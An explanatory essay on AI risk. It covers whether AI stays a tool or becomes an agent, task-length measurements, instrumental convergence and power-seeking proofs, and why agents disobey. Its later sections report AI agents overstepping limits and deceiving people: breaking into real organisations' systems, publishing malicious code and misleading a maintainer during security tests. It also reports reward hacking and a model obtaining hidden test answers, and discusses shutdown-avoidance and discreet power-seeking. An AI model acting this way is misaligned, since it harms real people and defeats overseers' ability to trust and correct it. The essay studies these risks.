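*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to the idea that AI can remain just a tool. He argues that AIs will become agents mostly because people want them to. For example, people would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions. An AI that does the whole job is worth more than one that only gives advice about it, and a company that insists on building advisers will lose to one that doesn't.

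Gwern's economic argument depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step holds back a whole process. If a person's checks take up a share *f* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. For example, if an agent takes fifty minutes to do a job and a person takes ten minutes to check it, the checks take a sixth of the time, so a faster agent can make the process at most six times as fast. Once the agent needs only one minute, the checks take ten of the eleven minutes, and the obvious way to save time is to drop the person. His example is automated share trading, where the time a human supervisor takes is a crippling disadvantage.

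He adds that the person may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked from the moves it suggested, and from about 2007 more and more games were decided by a human partner's mistake, sometimes a wrong click of the mouse. Chess is unusually favourable to machines, however, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. A café owner who checks a contract has information that the agent lacks, such as her plan to close next year.

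Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent and more useful than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a problem and what to look up. He offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent could always decline to act and merely report, as a tool does, and it does better when acting helps. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful, as Gwern acknowledges. It addresses only performance, not safety.

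Language models since then have given this second argument mixed support. Their pre-training on text they did not choose suggests that a system can learn a great deal without acting. But Gwern points out that people with goals wrote that text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate someone pursuing a goal. He had thought this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could play such roles.

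*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a powerful AI tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources she has, those resources include the AI itself. It may be the most capable of them, so the best plan could well be to put the AI in charge. She would still have to accept that plan, and could ask for one that leaves the AI out, but that plan would be worse by her own measure, and her competitor might not ask for the same restriction.

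*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an online supplement to a book that warns of human extinction. It says companies are making their AIs more agentic because users want it, which is hard to dispute. It also claims that training AIs to be more effective makes them more "driven", whether or not anyone intends it. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that a model can take steps nobody chose, but weaker evidence that it has a goal of its own, because o1 still seems to have been working on the job it was given.

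### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, accepted that AI might become superintelligent but denied that it had to become a single powerful agent to get there. He pictured a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job. His main example is a translation system, which takes in one text, puts out another, and is finished. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge at the text, and plans about the future of the world would not help it translate.

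Some of the services could build new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler expected some of the products to be agents with particular tasks, but he rejected the idea that an all-purpose agent is the natural route to advanced AI, or that one is worth the danger once people have the services.

Drexler's answer to the pressure that Gwern describes depends on how urgent a decision is. In missile defence or share trading, a delay of a second can mean defeat, so competition will push people to let machines act directly. High-level strategy unfolds over months or years. If an AI can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can pick one without losing much time. Drexler notes that the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy itself provides for an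 immediate response. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

This argument is persuasive about presidents and company directors, who have the time and the motive to hold on to power. It is less reassuring about the enormous number of middling decisions, such as the café's service contract, that are neither urgent nor important enough for anyone senior to review. Someone who picks from a menu of options also depends on whoever wrote it. Drexler recognised part of this problem, warning that competition could favour AI systems whose messages are perversely appealing. He also didn't claim that his services would be safe no matter who used them. They could help someone build a dangerous agent, which he classed as a danger from bad or reckless people.

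Drexler's forecast has partly held up. Companies do sell AI as a service, one request at a time, but they sell access to a few very general models rather than the many specialised systems he expected. The same model can translate a letter and then run an agent. The boundaries he described now depend largely on the software and permissions around a model, which a customer can change much more easily than the model itself.

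### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest current case that people can keep AI a tool. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They predict that people can stay in control of AI and recommend that they do, but they don't claim that AI will remain a tool whatever people do.

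Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect the capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but argue that control depends on power, and that people decide how much of it to give an AI system. People who use AI also gain from its progress, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in only a few tasks, such as chess, are humans so slow that they add nothing. Where a real job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

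They don't expect a person to approve every step, because they think this would lose most of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. Gwern makes nearly the same argument. They rely instead on methods from other kinds of engineering. One is "least privilege", which gives an agent access only to what its job requires, so the café's agent might have a card with a £900 limit. Designers can also make actions reversible and add circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses some threshold.

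Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want control, because an agent that misbehaves is a bad product. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They see the same pattern in driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, prospered, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that people will constantly be tempted to let AI complete ever larger jobs from end to end, but they think the resulting errors will discourage this.

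Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that companies follow their interests, but disagree about where those interests lead. The answer probably differs by industry. When a driverless car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was, so carelessness is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it's hard to trace a particular harm to a company's algorithm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though the pressure to remove slow humans may be strongest there. Their robot example works for a machine that fails early and visibly, but a system might behave well in tests and badly later. They know this, but regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with the help of other AI. Whether developers can is one of the main points experts disagree on.

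The newsletter version of *AI as Normal Technology* announces a companion guide, published in September 2025, and plans for a book. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw is an obvious candidate, but Krebs on Security's account suggests that it falls somewhat short, because its early users were mostly technical people and it was already causing problems for those responsible for security. Still, its quick adoption despite those problems is some evidence against the claim that poor control puts customers off.

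*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that it underestimates the changes superintelligent AI may bring. The essay could be popular for that reason and still be right. Other people share the goal of keeping AI a tool but think it will take much more to achieve. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that society "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to AGI that people can't control, while building many other kinds of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that drastic policy is unnecessary and that concentrating control of AI in a few hands would make society more fragile.

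### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thinks the industry is moving away from building AI as a tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors argue that companies are racing to build general-purpose agents, and that current training methods can give these agents goals that nobody specified and that conflict with human interests. As an alternative, they propose "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it.

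Scientist AI would learn to explain its data, not to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories about how the world works, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. It would consider several theories at once and weight each by how well it explains the evidence, to avoid becoming overconfident in any one.

This matters most when Scientist AI is used as a check on other AI systems, which may be its most practical use. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. Suppose it gives one theory a weight of 90% and another 10%, and the chance of harm is 1% under the first and 80% under the second. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or 8.9%. A system that used only the most probable theory would have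 estimated 1% and might have let the action through.

The proposal is a more careful version of Karnofsky's tool. It corrects the weakness in his summary step by training the system to be accurate, whereas chatbots are trained to please. But it shares his tool's other weakness, which is that anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Gwern's economic objection also applies, since a customer who wants a fridge won't be satisfied with a list of probabilities for different fridges. Using the system to guard agents avoids that objection, because companies could still sell agents. However, the paper describes a research programme, not a finished system, so nobody knows whether the approach would match the abilities of the agents it is supposed to check.

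Bengio's proposal also counts against casually calling AI "just a tool". Researchers would not need a new method for building systems without goals if current training reliably produced them.

### How long a job can an agent do alone?

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, has measured how large a job agents can complete without help. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI agent. Agents usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

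P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "50% time horizon". When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of forty-eight-hour tasks. The hours measure how much work the task contains, and the agent may finish much sooner.

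METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about twelve hours. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

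METR reported only that the horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least sixteen hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls any measurement above sixteen hours unreliable with METR's present tasks. To find where success drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. The estimate then depends heavily on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. The latest figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and is too uncertain to use for calculating a precise growth rate.

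An agent with a horizon of twelve hours fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer that long. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to score, unlike much office work, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee for a day and a half. Someone still has to check its work. But when the agent succeeds at a twelve-hour task, it has made nearly all of the hundreds of small decisions involved.

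### Which meanings survive

The claim that a person chooses each step is wrong as stated for AI agents. It fairly describes a chatbot that only answers questions, as well as most AI products from a few years ago. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the strongest case for calling AI a tool, don't defend the claim.

The claim that "AI has no goals of its own" is partly right. A chatbot that answers one question and stops comes close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, and an agent usually starts from a goal that a person gave it. But an agent told to buy a fridge by Friday has to set itself smaller goals that nobody chose, such as working around a shop that is out of stock. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle whether training also gives models lasting goals that differ from their users', a question Bengio would answer differently from Narayanan and Kapoor.

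The claim that people bear the responsibility holds up best, because it concerns what people owe one another and doesn't depend on how the machine works. Employers often have to answer for their employees' mistakes, even though they don't choose everything their employees do. A language model can't pay compensation, so blaming it, as many Americans are inclined to do, would in practice excuse a person or company. It is hard to work out which one should be held responsible. The café's unwanted service contract could be the fault of the owner, the firm that built the agent, the company that trained the model, or the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor would give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. *Governing AI Agents*, a policy paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no settled framework for dividing liability among the businesses involved,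 and notes that meaningful human intervention becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous. A company could therefore be fully responsible for an agent and still be unable to stop it in time.

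## Does a machine need feelings or malice to be dangerous?

The main theories of AI risk describe harm from a machine that has no attitude toward people at all. Two common reassurances about AI overlook this possibility. One is that a machine without emotions can't want to hurt anyone. The other is that a machine far more intelligent than people would also be wiser, and therefore kind. Someone can easily hold both beliefs, since both assume that harm comes from hatred or ambition, and the second adds that intelligence would cure them.

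### Goals without feelings

Suppose a farmer buys a program to run her irrigation pumps. It has a moisture target for each field, a weather forecast, and a simulation of what each pump setting would do over the coming week. Every hour it tries thousands of settings in the simulation, scores each by how close the fields come to their targets, and applies the best one. If a pump jams, the program runs another for longer. In a drought, the best-scoring setting may drain the village's well, because nobody included the village's water supply in the score.

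The program doesn't need an inner life to do any of this. It has a goal in a sense that helps us predict its behavior. If something blocks one route to the result, it finds another. It could leave the villagers without water without hating them.

The belief that an unfeeling machine can't want to harm anyone is right if wanting means feeling a desire. But a machine can cause harm without that kind of wanting, just as drivers who run over hedgehogs usually have no wish to hurt them.

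A language model is a harder case than the irrigation program because it doesn't contain a list of targets that anyone can read. Saying that an agent built from one has a goal means that it keeps steering towards some result as circumstances change. People can test that claim about behaviour without first settling whether the model is conscious.

### What people believe about machine consciousness

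Few people think today's AI is conscious, but many expect that some AI will be. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own viewpoint, as people do when they see, hear, or feel pleasure or pain. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median American adult gave 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. The averages for 2024 were about 12% and 16%, much higher than the medians, so a minority in each group must have thought it fairly likely that conscious AI already existed.

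Other respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 50%. The median answer was 2050 among both the public and researchers. These respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. In answer to a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%.

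An earlier survey suggests more belief in conscious machines. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences. That is compatible with a median of 5%, since a fifth of people can be convinced of something the typical person doubts. But the median respondent in the earlier survey also expected sentient AI within five years, which is harder to explain, though the two surveys used different words and questions. Both also predate today's systems.

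Dreksler's team found that 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Some who agreed may have thought that feelings would give a machine motives of its own. Others may have assumed that a conscious machine would be more capable, since most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any ability the survey listed.

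How dangerous a machine is depends on what it can do and what it steers towards, and consciousness doesn't determine either. A virus can be deadly even though it almost certainly has no feelings. Consciousness would matter a great deal to what people owe a machine, and it could indirectly affect control, because people might hesitate to switch off something they believed could suffer.

### Different goals, same means

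In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that will be present in advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot's only goal is to play good chess, and it can predict the results of its actions. Preventing someone from switching it off serves that goal better than allowing it, because the robot can't play chess once it is off. This reasoning doesn't require a fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to roughly that, and Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew understands it easily.

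Real chess programs do not behave this way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) dismisses the argument as misguided, which is fair for ordinary chess software. Such a program searches through board positions, which don't include its power cable or its owner. Omohundro's robot would need a model of the world that includes itself, its off switch and the people who might use it. An AI agent with a web browser and a bank card is closer to having such a model.

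Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a more careful thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom claimed that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discussed five such goals, with exceptions to each.

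| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself has less need to protect any one copy |
| Keeping its present goals | A later version with other goals would work for something else | A change of goals may win the trust of possible partners |
| Better reasoning | It leads to better decisions | Good advice may be available more cheaply |
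| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve nearly any goal | Rivals may already hold them |

Even a modest goal might lead an agent to use more and more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, because each test makes success very slightly more certain. This argument applies only if the agent tries to make success as probable as possible and gives up nothing it values by running more tests. An agent that stops when it has probably succeeded, as most people do, would have no reason to keep checking.

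Omohundro thought advanced AI would come to behave like a consistent maximiser. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles and waste his money. Omohundro expected a machine able to improve itself to remove such flaws. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

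The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that a drive to dominate comes from evolution. Our ancestors competed for mates and status, and machines have no such history, so on this view people who fear ambitious machines are imagining them as human. Bostrom likewise wrote that an artificial mind need not care about anything evolved creatures care about. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and noted that people fill in tax returns to save themselves trouble, without having a drive to do it. LeCun and Zador's objection therefore works against the fear of a machine that craves power, but mostly doesn't apply to one that acquires power because power is useful. The objection is also weaker for language models, because they learn from text written by people, some of them very ambitious.

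### Three draws in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these intuitions with a proof. They used a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies do under most reward functions, where a reward function assigns a reward to each state.

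Suppose an agent can choose "off" or "on". Choosing "off" leads to a single end state, O, where it stays for good. Choosing "on" lets it go to A, B or C and stay there. Each end state's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, with ties so unlikely that we can ignore them. Each end state therefore has a one in four chance of being the best, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will choose "on" in three draws out of four. With *n* end states reachable through "on", the fraction is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so with a thousand it is 99.9%.

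Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to O, A, B and C. O gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the others gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues do something closer to this. They start with any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare how many shuffles favour each choice. They prove that, under their conditions, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere other than a given dead end as favour staying in it. Larger fractions, such as the three in four here, depend on the particular case.

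The same paper defines power as, roughly, the value of the best future an agent can reach, averaged over many possible reward functions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with one possible future is worth 1/2 on average. The best of two futures is worth 2/3, and the best of three is worth 3/4. An agent that keeps its options open has more power in this sense, even if it has nobody to dominate.

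Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual points.

The proof about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. An agent that considered only its next step would compare O with the state immediately after "on", and if their values came from the same distribution, it would be equally likely to prefer either. The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its surroundings, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

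Seeking power is also not always the best choice in their model. In one example, an agent can choose between a route that gives it more power and one that gives it less. The route with more power is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for most goals it is a detour.

### Why a trained system isn't a random draw

Developers choose rewards deliberately. A company that trains an assistant to stop when asked is looking for one of the 6 arrangements that favour "off". The theorem shows that such arrangements are in the minority, but not that they are hard to find. Nearly every arrangement of letters is gibberish, yet people routinely write sentences. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be difficult to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

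A trained system also might not pursue its reward at all. The mathematics assumes that a reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals, according to a footnote in a version of the paper reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. The footnote describes this assumption as roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and untrue in others.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the theory closer to training. They consider every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learned one of them. They then prove that an agent choosing between shutting down and avoiding shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid shutdown. This answers part of the objection, because training rules out many goals but can leave open what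 the agent values in situations it didn't encounter during training. The proof still needs simplifying assumptions, including that the agent has learned a definite goal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a more awkward objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones, where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. With nine such dreams alongside A, B and C in the small case above, the best state would lie behind "on" in only 3 draws out of 12. Counting states would then imply that most agents would choose the dreams. If that were true, the danger would be easy to fix, but if it is absurd, because any sensible agent would see that the dreams are practically identical, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

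I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would surely not be swayed by the dreams. Outcomes should count separately only if the agent's goal treats them as different, and a goal about the outside world would treat all nine dreams much alike. This preserves the intuition behind the theorem, but it requires us to know something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

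### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this is enough to support the fear of AI takeover. That fear also requires that agents will actually pursue power, and that they'll pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help with many of his own goals and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

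Thorstad's example shows that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself predict a grab for it. But he stays out of the bank because of values he already has, and people disagree about whether training reliably gives AI systems similar values, so the example is less reassuring about machines. Bostrom's warning concerned an agent without such values. He wrote that it might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then stop once it expected to do better without people. Its good behaviour while it was weak would then be poor evidence of what it would do later.

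Thorstad also reports the doubts of another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. Gallow finds some support for the idea that a superintelligent agent would tend to preserve its options, but he argues that disempowering humans might not preserve them, because having fewer agents to deal with, for example, closes off possibilities. He adds that an agent biased towards keeping its options open might avoid irreversible choices without trying to make its other options as secure as possible.

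The argument has a gap, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. There is no formal account of whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others, only their conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But Gallow's point about having fewer agents to deal with seems weaker, because an agent could keep people around to deal with and still take away their ability to interfere.

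*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, but not the whole case for catastrophe. It argues that the idea is more likely to predict what AI agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This seems sensible, because an agent that could gain complete control wouldn't have to consider retaliation or the loss of useful partners, as one that could gain only a small advantage would. But this condition also makes the prediction hard to check before it matters, because no system has had that chance.

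It is hard to deny that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with most goals. But experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would pursue these two aims to the point of catastrophe.

### Would a superintelligence be kind?

Bostrom's other thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, so great intelligence need not bring wisdom or kindness. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one and anywhere on the other. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

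He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system can't have very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that intelligent machines tend to be cruel, or that developers can easily give a machine whatever goal they choose.

One argument for the orthogonality thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If so, an AI could know every truth about right and wrong and still not be moved to act on it. Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, and borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which doesn't matter to him at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick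 on Wednesday. We may well call him irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. This is close to what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies, though it sounds like a rebuttal of Bostrom. If intelligence brings no particular goals, it brings neither ambition nor benevolence. Pinker's point counts against the view that intelligent machines must by nature want to dominate, but it leaves open whether power would be useful to a machine with some other goal.

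The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk relies on two senses of "intelligence." When its supporters explain why a superintelligence could outwit humanity, they seem to mean general intelligence. In people, this includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject foolish ones, so a machine that had it might give up a foolish goal such as counting sand. When supporters explain why a superintelligence might pursue such a goal anyway, they mean only skill at finding means to ends, which might not be enough to outwit us.

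Bostrom answers part of this charge, because he openly used the narrow sense and argued that a system could greatly influence the world without being fully rational. Skill at prediction and planning does look like enough to outwit people if it extends to business, politics and computer security. He also argued that an agent has reason to protect its present goals, since a version of itself with new goals wouldn't serve the old ones. Yet people do revise their goals. Bostrom's own example is a couple who don't much like children but decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it. Nobody knows whether a machine could think well about everything else but be unable to judge whether its own goals were worth having.

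It is wrong to believe that a superintelligence would necessarily be kind, but it's less clear whether the systems that companies are likely to build would be. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only calculating the digits of pi than one with human values. Developers have since made their most capable systems from human writing and trained them on human ratings, so it's no longer obvious that the pi calculator would be easier to build.

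### Understanding what people mean

Older stories about dangerous AI often describe a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Thorstad quotes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available. He asked whether, if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would consider infecting everybody. It answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

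Thorstad's test is good evidence against the version of the story in which a machine causes harm because it misunderstands a request. A system able to design new drugs would almost certainly understand what people meant by curing cancer, and language models already interpret vague requests better than some people do.

But understanding what people want is different from acting on it. A con man has to understand what his victim values. In pre-training, a model learns what people mean and what they consider wrong because this helps it predict text, whether the text is a nurse's diary or a poisoner's. GPT-4o's reply shows that the model has this knowledge and that post-training has made it give decent answers to questions like Thorstad's, but not what an agent would do halfway through a long job if a harmful shortcut were available and nobody had asked about it.

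Correcting a system whenever it seeks power may not stop it from doing so. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn rewards. Punishing it when people notice could therefore teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. To do that, the system would need to understand well what people object to, and if its goals conflicted with theirs, a better understanding would make it more dangerous.

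## Will an AI do what it is told?

An AI will usually do what it is told, because its developers have trained it to follow instructions. No line of code guarantees that it will, though, and this trained behaviour is most reliable in situations that resemble the training.

An AI's habit of following instructions can fail because an instruction leaves something out, because the training score rewards something other than what the developers wanted, because the model learned a different goal that happened to fit the training cases, or because two instructions conflict. Real cases often involve more than one of these causes.

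### What the instruction leaves out

A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get her to the airport quickly doesn't add that he should keep off the pavement. Every instruction relies on unstated limits like this. Language models are good at recognising such limits when asked about them, as GPT-4o did with the cure for cancer, but an agent working on a hard task may still ignore them. The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

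His example came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access, so the conditions differed from those of a public product. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

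Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had prohibited it either, because it hadn't been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such an instruction. Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within its limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since an agent did the same thing in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to finish the job as intended.

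Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35, and the other five models accounted for none in 44 runs. Claude Mythos 5's rate is high, but the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports similar trouble in the company's own tests. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. At one organisation, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look and wrongly stated that they had no internet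 access. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the break-ins.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued even after its written reasoning had identified the system as real. Mythos 5's reasoning included the judgment that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after it had compromised a company's application.

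In July, Anthropic called all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but by September it had named two recurring alignment problems, a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and recklessness in narrowly pursuing a task. The later judgement seems better. The missing instruction explains why the models started, but a careful person given the same prompt would have stopped sooner.

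### When the score differs from the aim

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Suppose a company wants a program that counts the days between two dates. It scores each attempt on ten visible tests and keeps another twenty hidden. Program A contains a list of the ten expected answers and returns 0 for any other pair of dates. Program B does the calculation but treats 1900 as a leap year, so its count is off by one day whenever the end of February 1900 falls between the two dates.

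| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (list of answers) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 30 |
| B (real calculation) | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 27 of 30 |

Program A passes two hidden tests by luck, because each test counts the days between a date and itself. If the company chooses the program with the best visible score, it will choose A, which gets 90% of the hidden cases wrong, over B, which gets 10% wrong. In reinforcement learning, the harm extends beyond this choice, because the training program strengthens whatever led to A and makes similar lists more likely.

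Selection can also turn a rare fault into a common one. Suppose one attempt in a hundred contains a list of answers, and no other attempt passes all ten visible tests. If the company generates a hundred attempts and keeps the top scorer, the chance that it keeps one with a list of answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The obvious remedy is to score programs on the hidden tests, which works only while those tests stay hidden. In June, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in one it obtained source code containing the expected answer.

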